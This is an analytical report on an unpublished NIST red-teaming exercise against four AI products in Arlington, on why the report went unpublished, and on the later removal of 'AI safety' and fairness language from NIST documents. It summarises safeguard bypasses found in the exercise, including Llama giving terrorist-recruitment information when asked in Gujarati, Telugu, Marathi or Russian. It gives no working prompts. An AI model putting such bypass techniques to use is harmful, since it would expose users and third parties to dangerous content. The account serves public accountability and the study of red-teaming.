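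Sources disagree about how many red teamers there were. Kennedy and colleagues say that the organisers selected them from the 30 highest scorers online, and *Red Teaming 2* says that the top 30 were invited. The Decoder gives the number as "around 40 AI researchers", which may include organisers or company staff, since company representatives attended. "AI researchers" is also too narrow, because at least one red teamer had a doctorate in the humanities. That participant described working with others on chat, document retrieval and video avatars, and talking with officials from NIST, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House science office.

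NIST AI 600-1 has twelve risk categories, and the organisers' paper does not name the six they used. NIST's slides list all twelve:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities
- confabulation (invented facts)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
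- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

The Decoder mentions tests for spreading disinformation, leaking private data and encouraging unhealthy emotional bonds with an AI system. These correspond to the categories of information integrity, data privacy and human-AI configuration. A few of the other categories would have made little sense to test in Arlington, because prompting a chatbot can't measure a data centre's environmental impact and rarely reveals problems in a product's supply chain.

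### The 139 findings

The red teamers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder, whose account draws on WIRED's reporting. Some of these attacks made systems disclose personal data, and some produced guidance for cyberattacks. The red teamers helped to write up the results. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), the participant with the humanities doctorate wrote that "the report we wrote" on the vulnerabilities they had found and the exploits they had used "was never published", and credited WIRED with revealing the work in August 2025.

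Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference a year after the exercise. They promise to discuss the exercise's "scientifically significant results", but the paper doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities or any results for the four products.

A single confirmed successful attack disproves a claim that a safeguard always holds. It also gives the system's owner something to fix, and company staff in the room could start on it at once. The findings were also evidence about who can break these systems, which would have been useful to a developer who had planned only for professional hackers. The humanities graduate concluded in *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language is often enough to get past a model's safeguards, without highly technical attacks.

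It is hard to judge whether 139 findings is a lot because The Decoder doesn't report how many attempts the teams made. If they made 200, about 70% worked and the safeguards were close to useless. If they made 13,900, only 1% worked. With 30 to 40 red teamers, the total comes to between three and five findings each, but that doesn't show how many attempts failed.

NIST knew it needed this information. The measures in the plan for the ARIA pilot included the percentage of successful attacks and the number of prompts needed to find a vulnerability. The questionnaire for the pilot's red teamers covered how many attacks they had tried in each scenario and how many had worked. Their answers depend on memory and honesty, and people will differ over whether five rewordings of a request are one attack or five. Even so, the answers would give readers some idea of how hard the red teamers had to work.

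In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a similar programme, also run by Humane Intelligence, which tested language models that summarised clinical notes and a chatbot that gave medical advice. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the programme found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases". That is almost six times the Arlington figure, but the total alone does not show that the military's systems were six times as unsafe, because the Pentagon counted biases as well as security failures and called all of them "potential".

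The Arlington total also needs a baseline. If a system gives out information that anyone can find with a search engine, it has broken its rules without making an attacker much more capable. A fair test would measure uplift, the subject of NIST's November 2026 draft, by comparing people who use the system with people who have only the internet. Running the same attacks on a product with and without its safeguards would help show whether the safeguards work.

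The total is also hard to interpret because it combines four different systems. Llama is a general-purpose model that other companies build on, whereas Robust Intelligence sold protection against attacks, so a successful attack would mean something different for each. The Decoder does not break the total down by system or risk category, so one weak product could account for most of the findings. The companies had also volunteered, and they may have been more confident in their safeguards than the rest of the industry or more eager for free testing.

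The testers were also unusual in that they were chosen for having done well online. That was sensible if the aim was to find as many flaws as possible, but their success is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office worker would encounter the same problems. It may also understate what a determined attacker could do, since the teams had only two days, according to The Decoder.

NIST defines risk in its slides as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. A count of successful attacks, such as the headline figure of 139, measures neither. According to the same slides, ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance.

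Other organisers of public red teaming faced the same problem. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, praised an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference for its emphasis on process and rigour, and asked whether companies' own red teams went beyond adversarial prompts. Late in 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with Singapore's media regulator on bias across nine countries and languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, its data proved useful for building test benchmarks. A collection of attacks can stay useful in this way because other people can run the same tests on later models and calculate a rate themselves.

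### The verdict on NIST AI 600-1

The red teamers also had to judge the framework. Some of its categories were too vaguely defined to be useful in practice, according to The Decoder, which does not say which ones. Kennedy and colleagues report the same criticism of the field in general, that popular lists of harms are "too general to be readily operationalizable", because what counts as harmful depends on the norms and values of the place where people use the system.

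This can go wrong with human-AI configuration, a category that includes emotional attachment to a chatbot. A red teamer has to decide which outputs encourage that attachment. A declaration of love probably does, but a friendly sign-off or a question about the user's day is harder to classify, and may be what the developer of a customer-service product wants. Two teams could get the same replies from the same system and report different numbers of failures, partly because one read the category more broadly.

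NIST had partly solved this in the online stage with test packets that specified what a system could reveal and what it had to withhold, down to the season and episode of a television series. Annotators still could not decide 15% of the uncalibrated cases. Red teamers who had to work from the framework's broad categories would have had more trouble.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) takes a more favourable view of NIST AI 600-1. It argues that the document makes NIST's general advice on risk concrete for language models by naming specific dangers, such as leaks of sensitive data, and proposing actions that testers can turn into objectives and pass marks. The review describes teams that match their planned tests to items in the framework, then record the failures and fixes as evidence that they are managing the risk.

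Both views can be right, because they concern different uses of the framework. A company's own team can use it as a checklist, taking its time, choosing the items that suit its product and setting its own pass marks. In Arlington the red teamers had to apply the categories to four unfamiliar products at short notice. A government buyer comparing two suppliers' test results would face the same difficulty, since each supplier would have defined a pass in its own way.

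The Arlington verdict warrants some caution. Kennedy, the lead author of the organisers' paper, had already co-written another paper arguing that lists of harms need adapting to local circumstances before testers can use them. The organisers set out to address that criticism, so they were likely to notice evidence for it. The exercise also covered only six of the twelve categories, and people who had spent two days red-teaming may not be the best judges of a document meant for managers.

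Even with those reservations, the assessment of the framework was probably more useful to the public than the number of findings. The 139 findings concerned particular versions of four products in October 2024, which their owners could repair or replace. NIST AI 600-1 is guidance for any organisation that uses generative AI, and a badly defined category confuses each one that tries to test for it. NIST could also have acted on the criticism itself by rewriting the weak definitions or adding examples of a pass and a failure. Publishing the criticism would have carried little security risk, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that a definition is vague.

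NIST has continued to develop the testing method. In September 2026 it published a manual to help organisations plan evaluations in the style of ARIA, which appears in its list of publications alongside the pilot report. But NIST has not published what the Arlington red teamers concluded about the risk categories that such evaluations would test for.

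## Why the red-teaming report was not published

The report was finished near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST did not release it. People who spoke anonymously to WIRED in 2025 said officials withheld it while Biden was still president because they feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The public accounts contain no claim that Trump's team asked NIST to hold the report back or knew about it. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to The Decoder, so there is no official explanation.

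### From the exercise to WIRED's story

The Arlington exercise ended on 26 October 2024, ten days before the presidential election and less than three months before the inauguration on 20 January 2025. Most of the report must therefore have been written after Trump had won, though the exact date on which it was finished is not public. The red teamer with the humanities doctorate, who helped to write the report, points to the change of president in *unofficial publication*: "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". The post supports the timing, but what it implies about the motive is only an inference, and it appeared after WIRED's story.

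NIST officials had some reason to be nervous that winter. During the transition, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* described "looming uncertainty" over the agency's AI work, because Trump had pledged to repeal the Biden order behind much of it. But the work also had Republican defenders, including Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-led the Senate's AI caucus. He said NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across the government.

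Fear of the incoming administration can explain only why the report was not published before 20 January. After that date the new leadership controlled the report and could have released it. Nobody has said publicly whether Trump's appointees read the report and rejected it, or never heard of it. Officials under Trump have left it unpublished for more than 22 months, compared with a few weeks, or at most twelve, under Biden.

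It is also unclear who in the Biden administration decided not to publish the report. If an appointee refused to approve it, that was political clearance in the usual sense. If a career manager decided not to send it forward, NIST was censoring itself, and the authors had no refusal to appeal. NIST's 2024 scientific integrity policy, which bans unreasonable delay, was in force at the time and seems to cover this case. It had no visible effect, and there is no public record of a complaint.

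### What NIST released around the change of president

If fear of the new administration was strong, it should show in what else NIST published that winter. The closest comparison is with ARIA, the programme behind the online stage of the same competition. NIST staff and associates set out ARIA's methods on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the election. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) lists harmful bias among AI risks. It describes plans to score applications on four dimensions, including "Fair & Harmful Bias Managed", and to document the diversity of the people who labelled the test dialogues. A note by the law firm Fenwick, *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2024), shows that the document was already public on 20 December.

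Five days before the inauguration, the AI Safety Institute released a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST took public comments until 15 March 2025, so the institute knew the guidance would still be unfinished when the new administration took over.

Publication continued under Trump. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Several of the other releases below come from NIST's *Search Publications*.

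| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| By 20 December 2024 | Design document for ARIA |
| 15 January 2025 | Second draft of the misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1 |
| 20 January 2025 | *Trump takes office* |
| 14 March 2025 | Plans for testing AI image generators, and systems that detect their output |
| 24 March 2025 | Classification of attacks on AI systems |
| 29 April 2025 | New edition of a plan for international work on AI standards |
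| 20 June 2025 | Laboratory study of the risks of AI-designed proteins |
| 25 June 2025 | Results of a 2024 pilot on AI-written text |
| 13 November 2025 | Report on the ARIA pilot, including its online red teaming |

NIST had already published the April plan once, in July 2024. The abstract of that first edition opens with Biden's executive order, while the new one opens with the Commerce Department's role in developing the plan. NIST could therefore change a document's political framing and keep the document in circulation. It could have tried the same with the Arlington report if the framing was the problem.

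These comparisons are imperfect. NIST posted the ARIA design document on the programme's website rather than in its numbered series of reports, which may have made it easier to clear. Neither that document nor the misuse guidance contained test results. Still, officials who were afraid to mention AI risk or bias after the election are unlikely to have released both.

### Fear of the incoming administration

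This explanation has the best sources. The Decoder says several people familiar with the matter gave it to WIRED, whereas the other explanations come from one participant's suspicion or from people whose connection to the decision is unclear. It also fits the dates. But all the sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell whether they sat in on the decision or heard about it from colleagues. People who worked on a shelved report may also prefer a political explanation to a mundane one.

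NIST released other AI safety documents, so there was no general freeze, and any fear must have been about particular publications. The Arlington report does look riskier than the documents that came out. It described successful attacks on the products of four companies, and it criticised NIST AI 600-1, which NIST had written under the order that Trump was promising to repeal. Its 139 ways to break AI systems were also much more likely to make headlines than a plan for labelling dialogues. This explanation is a guess, since none of the accounts identifies the passages that worried officials. Testing a named American product did not by itself prevent publication, since the joint American and British pre-deployment evaluation was released.

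A former NIST staff member told WIRED that getting similar studies published had been "very difficult" even under Biden, which fits less well with the idea that the resistance began suddenly in November. The Decoder reports that the staff member compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco, which suggests pressure over the subject matter and not only slow paperwork. If the staff member is right, the report already faced obstacles before the election and might have stalled under a Democratic successor too. One anonymous remark isn't enough to establish who was applying the pressure, or why officials who wanted AI safety to be a Biden achievement would have resisted research on it.

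WIRED also reported that this was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for the same reason. It did not name the others, so the claim is hard to test. The ARIA dialogues could be among them. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that NIST planned to publish anonymised dialogues after each series of evaluations, which would have let other researchers check the labels and reuse the attacks. The programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, has software, training slides and a recording of a November 2024 workshop, but no dialogues. It does not list the Arlington report either, but it also omits the ARIA pilot report, which NIST did publish, so the page may be out of date.

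### Diversity, weapons and technology companies

According to The Decoder, an unnamed participant in the exercise suspects that NIST suppressed the report because of political resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A participant would know whether the report covered DEI topics, but not necessarily why NIST held it back.

Some of the report's content could have drawn objections from readers hostile to DEI. The red teamers got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. This is a counter-terrorism problem that any administration would want fixed, but it can also be described as a failure to serve all users equally, and those readers might consider only that description.

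The DEI theory doesn't explain the original choice well, because the ARIA design document discussed harmful bias openly in December 2024. It better explains what happened after January 2025, when hostility to DEI became government policy. The pilot report of November 2025 partly tests the theory. Its example results cover only validity and reliability, although the design document had planned four dimensions, including fairness. This may have been a retreat from the subject, but the results also leave out safety, and a team short of time would sensibly begin with the easiest dimension. The appendix of NIST's report also reproduces the red teamers' instructions for the meal-planning test, which describe the task as a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias". NIST may have kept the phrase because changing it would have misreported what the testers had read.

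Another theory is that the government's attention had moved to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The government was certainly interested in weapons. The January misuse guidance is aimed at powerful models that people could use to cause harm, and the protein study of June 2025 concerned biosecurity. Yet the government had those priorities before Trump won, and they did not stop NIST from publishing on other subjects. In March 2025, for example, NIST issued a plan for testing image generators, which have little to do with nuclear weapons. A change of priorities is a good reason not to hold another exercise like the one in Arlington, but a poor reason to withhold a finished report, which would have taken little further work to publish.

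None of the accounts gives the security risk of publishing the report as the reason it was withheld. The report did document the exploits the red teamers had used, and publishing a working prompt for obtaining terrorist contacts would be reckless, but NIST could have removed the prompts. NIST later published results from a different red-teaming competition, describing families of attacks that worked across several models.

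WIRED also reported a theory that the government was seeking closer relations with big technology firms and did not want to embarrass them. Only two of the four products belonged to large companies: Meta owned Llama, and Cisco had bought Robust Intelligence. All four owners had applied to take part and had representatives in the room, so the results can't have surprised them, though they might still have objected to publication. Kennedy and colleagues leave the four companies unnamed and thank "partners who have chosen to remain anonymous", which may mean that someone had asked for or been promised confidentiality. If so, that would be an ordinary commercial reason for withholding the names and would not require a political motive. NIST already had a way to publish results without naming products, since its ARIA pilot report calls the products it covers Application A, B and C.

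### Ordinary delay

Any explanation has to allow for how slowly NIST publishes. Amironesei and colleagues published the ARIA pilot report on 13 November 2025, just over a year after the red teaming it covers. The results of the 2024 pilot on AI-written text did not appear until late June 2025. At the pace of the ARIA report, the Arlington report would also have come out in November 2025. WIRED's story appeared in August 2025, nine or ten months after the exercise, when the delay was not yet unusual for NIST.

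Ordinary delay could explain why the Arlington report was not published in 2025, but it is much less convincing as the whole explanation for 2026. More than 25 months have passed since the exercise, roughly twice as long as the ARIA report took. The ARIA team also had to label and score hundreds of dialogues before it had anything to report, whereas the Arlington report was written within about three months.

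Neglect is harder to rule out. Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA during the pilot, had left for a private consultancy by the time Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper in October 2025. Four of the twelve people who wrote the design document, including Schwartz, are not credited on the pilot report published the following month. A finished report can easily stay unpublished if the person who wanted it released has left and the new managers did not ask for it. But the other eight did publish the pilot report, so NIST still had people who could have prepared the Arlington report for release.

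The most plausible history combines several of these causes. Officials who already found it hard to publish may have decided in the last weeks of Biden's term that a report likely to attract attention could wait. In this account, the people who cared about the report then left, and the new administration had no reason to revive criticism of a framework it disliked. This would explain the timing and why other releases went ahead, and it would mean that no single official had to decide that the public should not see the report. However, only the first part, about the last weeks of Biden's term, is supported by testimony, which is anonymous.

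### How the findings came out

WIRED's August 2025 story revealed the report's existence, the number of successful attacks and the complaint that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague. It relied on people willing to discuss work their sponsor had not released. The September blog post by the red teamer with the humanities doctorate supports the story. The post is valuable because it is first-hand and does not rely on anonymous press quotes, though it gives none of the findings in detail.

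The organisers published their own paper in October 2025. In it, Kennedy and colleagues called the Arlington sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although WIRED had named NIST two months earlier. They may have used the phrase because of a contract term, or because someone at the agency asked them to. They were similarly vague about the framework, writing that one aim of the exercise was to assess NIST AI 600-1 but, a paragraph later, calling the source of the six risk categories only "a leading AI risk typology".

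The same paper describes the organisers' exercise with Singapore's media regulator. It names the regulator throughout, lists one of the regulator's officials as a co-author, and reports that Singapore's government is following up the problems that the testers found. By contrast, no author lists NIST as an employer. The American exercise was the first of its kind held in person, and its sponsor is the only government sponsor that the paper does not name.

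These disclosures are a poor substitute for the report. They establish roughly what happened in Arlington but omit most of what another tester would need, including which categories were vague, how the teams counted a success and what changes they recommended. Readers also have to trust WIRED's sources for the figure of 139, because nobody has published the underlying list.

### What the delay cost users of the framework

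NIST AI 600-1 was six months old at the inauguration, and organisations were starting to build their own tests around it. The Arlington teams had already tried this and found that some of its categories did not work well in practice. No public source reported this finding for more than six months after the inauguration, so a company planning a red team that spring would have had to discover the same weaknesses for itself.

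Small companies probably lost the most. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises are particularly useful to small and medium-sized businesses, which may not be able to do such testing without help. A firm with ten employees that sells an office assistant can't afford to find out by experiment which parts of a government framework are usable, as Google or OpenAI can. The four companies in Arlington could learn from the attacks they had watched, but their competitors and customers got nothing until the leak, which gave them only examples.

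Withholding the report also hurt the government. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for testing much like the Arlington exercise, and agencies preparing that testing would have benefited from an account of what had gone wrong the first time. Agencies that knew the report existed could presumably ask NIST for a copy.

The delay in publishing the Llama finding could have left a security problem in place. Meta could block the Gujarati and Telugu attacks in its next version, but that would not repair the copies of Llama that other companies already run on their own computers. A published warning that left out the prompts would have given businesses that had tested their chatbots only in English a reason to check other languages.

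## The 2025 removal of "AI safety" and fairness language

The Arlington report at least exists, so people can ask why NIST has not released it. Political choices can also affect research earlier, through the wording of the notices and contracts that set out which skills an agency wants from outside organisations and what the joint work is for. A university group that measures discrimination is less likely to apply if the notice does not ask for that skill, and if it does not apply, it has no say in which projects the partners choose. A report can then go unwritten without anyone having to block it. NIST's scientific integrity policy does not prevent this, because it leaves research priorities to managers and the department.

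### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, NIST issued a revised CRADA to consortium members. WIRED's article on the change, which EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, quotes the main differences.

| Part of the agreement | Earlier text | Text of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | None of the three |
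| Work on synthetic content | Tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance"; "labeling synthetic content" | Neither |
| Priorities | No such request | "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| Testing tools, in one working group | No such aim | "to expand America's global AI position" |

Provenance records show where an image or recording came from and how people have altered it, and labels identify images and recordings made by a machine. Both help people recognise deepfakes.

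Much of the new vocabulary came from politics. Trump's January 2025 order on AI had called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The 2024 Republican platform, as quoted by The National, promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". One researcher who had worked with the institute asked WIRED what it even means for humans to flourish. The question is fair, because staff at a measurement agency would need a definition of flourishing before they could test for it.

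It is less clear who decided on the text. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit that was working with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She spoke on the record, but she was an outside partner and may have inferred this from the wording. WIRED could not establish whether David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, or anyone else there was involved. NIST staff could have copied the phrases from the president's order without being told to.

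Biderman also said she was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". The administration was reportedly preparing to dismiss most of the institute's staff at the time, so NIST may have changed the wording partly to protect the work. If so, the research changed less than the new text implies.

### What the agreement requires of members

Consortium members agree to contribute to joint projects, and NIST asks them for technical expertise, for models, data or products, and for practical help such as workshop space. Under federal law, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but cannot pay its partners, so NIST had no grants to withdraw when it changed the text.

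None of the changes WIRED quoted forbids members to study safety or fairness. A university could still test hiring software for racial bias with its own money and publish the results. But the agreement affects what the partners do together, and an employee who wants to spend a day a week working on fairness with NIST has a harder time persuading managers when the agreement no longer mentions fairness. Companies that sell to the government also have a commercial reason to treat a deleted phrase as a warning.

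The WIRED article said it was unclear whether the new wording would have much effect on most researchers' work. The new priority also had some substance, since researchers can measure political bias in AI systems. The article cites a 2021 study of Twitter's recommendation algorithm, which found that users were more likely to see right-leaning perspectives.

### Lutnick's reasons for the new name

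The word "safety" was removed from the institute's name in June 2025. Announcing the change, Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had gone on too long under the guise of national security, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed institute would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to a Verge article reposted by techyes. It would also investigate "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of America's adversaries.

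The old institute had worked on national security from early on, although the word "demonstrable" implies that it had spent its time on speculative risks. Some of the harms missing from Lutnick's list are also easy to demonstrate. A tester can give a lending system two applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the answers. Such discrimination is probably easier to prove than a chatbot's contribution to a chemical weapon. Lutnick's list therefore reflects a choice about which harms the federal government should worry about, rather than a stricter standard of evidence.

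JD Vance had signalled the choice in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that nobody from the institute had been invited. A former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that losing track of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous later.

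Even before Trump returned to office, some members of both parties had backed a bill to rename the institute. Representative Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce it, with Center for AI Advancement and Reliability as the institute's new name. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name days after the Paris summit. The British government also explicitly dropped bias and AI-driven disinformation from the institute's focus, according to Fortune (2025). A Labour government thus narrowed its institute's work in much the same way, though the timing suggests that it may have been considering the US government's views.

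Tech Policy Press objected more to the American institute's new duty to secure US dominance of international standards than to what the institute had lost. It read the duty as a sign that the institute wanted "capture" rather than collaboration, but conceded that the United States had also used the Biden-era institute to assert its dominance.

### The AI Action Plan and the unrevised framework

The clearest documented case of political direction came on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. By NIST's count, the plan recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. One of these actions is for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The instruction is public, and NIST repeats it on its website.

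The plan also supported testing. It called for a government AI hackathon, much like the Arlington exercise, in which American academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. It also called for NIST to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration evidently accepted that Chinese chatbots, at least, can mislead the public on a large scale.

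On the same day, Trump signed an order against "ideological agendas" in the AI models that the government buys. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order bans agencies from contracting for chatbots that display partisan bias, which the order defines by reference to DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Sacks said that DEI was the main target, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order gave the new language a financial consequence that the consortium agreement lacked, because a company that fails a buyer's test loses the sale. The institute already helps to evaluate AI systems for purchase.

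NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction on the AI RMF. In March 2026 it told its advisers that a revised framework was still to come. By June the framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a one-line notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, thirteen months after the plan, NIST still described the new version as "in progress" on a separate resource site, above the unaltered 2023 text. NIST does not appear to have released a revised version by early December. The one notable addition to the framework this year is an April 2026 concept note for a companion guide on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

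The 2023 text therefore still applies. It lists "safe" and "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, and warns that AI without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities.

How much NIST will have to remove depends on how literally it takes the instruction. The framework's executive summary discusses equity, the environment and the planet, but does not mention misinformation, DEI or climate change. Most readers will hardly notice if NIST deletes only the named terms, but if it removes the ideas behind them, it will have to drop fairness from the list of characteristics, along with the advice that depends on it. NIST has not said which reading it has adopted, and the difficulty of choosing may be one reason for the delay. A company that adopts the framework today knows that the government intends to cut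 parts of it but not which parts, so it has some reason to skip the sections on fairness.

### The consortium's return in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST relaunched the consortium as the NIST AI Consortium. The Biden administration had set it up to support "safe and trustworthy AI". In its announcement, NIST said that the consortium would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. It named six task groups:

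- preliminary drafts of standards for testing AI systems
- annotation of test results for ARIA
- gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)
- templates for documenting datasets, models and systems
- chemical and biological security

BENGAL is evidence that the administration did not simply erase the old subjects. NIST says the group, which has "bias" in its name, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. NIST used the word "misinformation" in a press release ten months after the White House told it to remove the word from the AI RMF.

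However, the group's purpose is narrower than its name suggests. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that analysts can rely on language models. An analyst needs to know whether a model slants its summary of a foreign conflict. The research may also help job applicants whom screening tools have wrongly rejected, but NIST's description doesn't require the group to study such cases.

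The 2025 deletions also remain in effect in the list of skills that NIST wants from members. The version that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 includes governance, security vulnerabilities, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis, but not safety, responsible AI, fairness or red teaming. A group that studies fairness could still apply under governance or testing methods, but it would have to describe its work in those terms.

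The October list also uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier versions used "AI", as the order of September 2026 requires. The change removes no subject from the list, and NIST applied it unevenly: it still asks applicants about their "AI expertise" in the form below the list. But the change shows how closely the White House now attends to agencies' vocabulary. Giella reports that Trump has called anyone who does not use the new term "the enemy". In December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

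### The amendment and its limits on speech

Existing consortium members did not have to reapply. The official notice, NIST (2026), said they "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction", while the press release said they must sign. NIST sent a draft amendment to every original member with an active agreement.

The amendment restricts what members may say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, says members may describe the consortium publicly only with a fixed statement, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI. It says "any further public statements should not be made" and that NIST will take "appropriate action" against members who go further. Members may share news about the consortium on social media if NIST published it first. A member planning an outside article, such as an opinion piece, should send the draft to NIST staff, who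 will have the public affairs office review and clear it.

An ordinary reason for such a rule is that companies like to advertise their links with NIST, and customers could easily mistake membership for approval of a product. The fixed statement says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse them. But a ban on implied endorsements would have dealt with that problem, and this rule goes much further. Taken literally, it would stop a member from saying that a task group had dropped a project on discrimination, or even that the group was doing good work.

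The rule seems to cover only statements about the consortium, so a university can presumably still publish a paper on biased hiring software without asking anyone. But the rule extends something like political clearance to people outside the government, because the office that handles NIST's own press material now also reviews what its partners write. It also makes it harder to learn whether the change of wording affected the work, since the members are the people who would know.

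FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That secrecy began under Biden, so outsiders have no good account of the consortium's work on safety and fairness before those terms were removed.

### The dispute over political language

The administration's defenders say the earlier language was already political. In their platform, Republicans accused Biden's order on AI of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology, and NIST did much of its 2024 AI work under that order. Fairness does involve value judgements. A lending model can approve equal shares of two groups or apply the same standard of risk to everyone, but it often cannot do both. On this view, an agency that tells companies to manage "harmful bias" has taken a side on a contested question.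 Trump said the government would now deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

Critics fear that the changes will discourage work on harms that affect ordinary people. A researcher at a consortium member organisation, who spoke to WIRED anonymously for fear of reprisal, said that algorithms that discriminate by income or other demographics might now go unchecked. Brookings said the Action Plan itself sounded like top-down censorship. Opponents of the procurement order told Axios that its demand for "neutral" models is vague and impossible to meet. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) contrasted the directive with NIST's long-guarded reputation for staying out of politics.

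The defenders are right that "fairness" is not a purely technical term, and a new government could reasonably have asked NIST to state which definition it was using. But the replacement is less neutral than the original. A test for ideological bias should detect a slant in any direction, but the procurement order's only examples of bias are ideas associated with the left. Deleting "misinformation" and "climate change" from a risk framework leaves organisations without advice on either subject and doesn't make the framework impartial about them.

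### Changes in the research itself

NIST continued to work on deepfakes after the topic was removed from the agreement. Its March 2026 slides list tests of AI-generated text, images, video and code, and of deepfakes. They also describe a project, suggested by the Action Plan, to give forensic examiners a reliable way to check whether a recording is genuine. A first kit of tools and data is planned for September 2026. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the consortium notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's focus areas, so provenance may have returned as well.

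The emphasis has still shifted. Labels and provenance records depend on the companies that make and distribute AI content, and can warn anyone who sees a fake. Forensic tools depend on an examiner, who usually works after the fake has spread. Courts need that forensic help, but a voter who sees a faked video the night before an election needs the warning that a label or provenance record can give.

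Research on accidents and misuse also continued under new labels. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. The workshop's report, announced in the NIST bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Most people in the field would call that AI safety, but the bulletin does not use the phrase. It cites the Action Plan as the reason for the work.

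NIST has also started new work on performance. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The consortium seems to have been largely idle for a time. The May 2026 notice called its research "ongoing", but the FAQ said that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, and NIST described itself as "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security. Hostility to the old vocabulary does not easily explain the interruption of that group's work, because Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks included chemical weapons and biosecurity. The more likely cause is general disruption, including the loss of staff and the long wait for a new agreement.

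Fairness is the clearest case in which the research seems to have shrunk along with the wording. None of the six task groups has discrimination as its stated subject. The example results in the ARIA pilot report had already left out fairness. When NIST presented its AI work to its advisers in March 2026, the 28 slides did not mention bias or fairness, and "equity" appeared only in the instruction to delete it from the AI RMF. Staff may have chosen the slides to suit the administration, and individual researchers may still be studying fairness, but if they are, NIST has stopped telling the public about it.

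## Which evaluations the institute published and which it kept

An agency can also shape the public record after research is finished by choosing which results to publish. The institute said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. It had published five reports on them by then, and it published three more by September.

| Published | Model tested | Developer | Country |
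|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (with the UK institute) | Anthropic | US |
| 18 December 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI | US |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | China |
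| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

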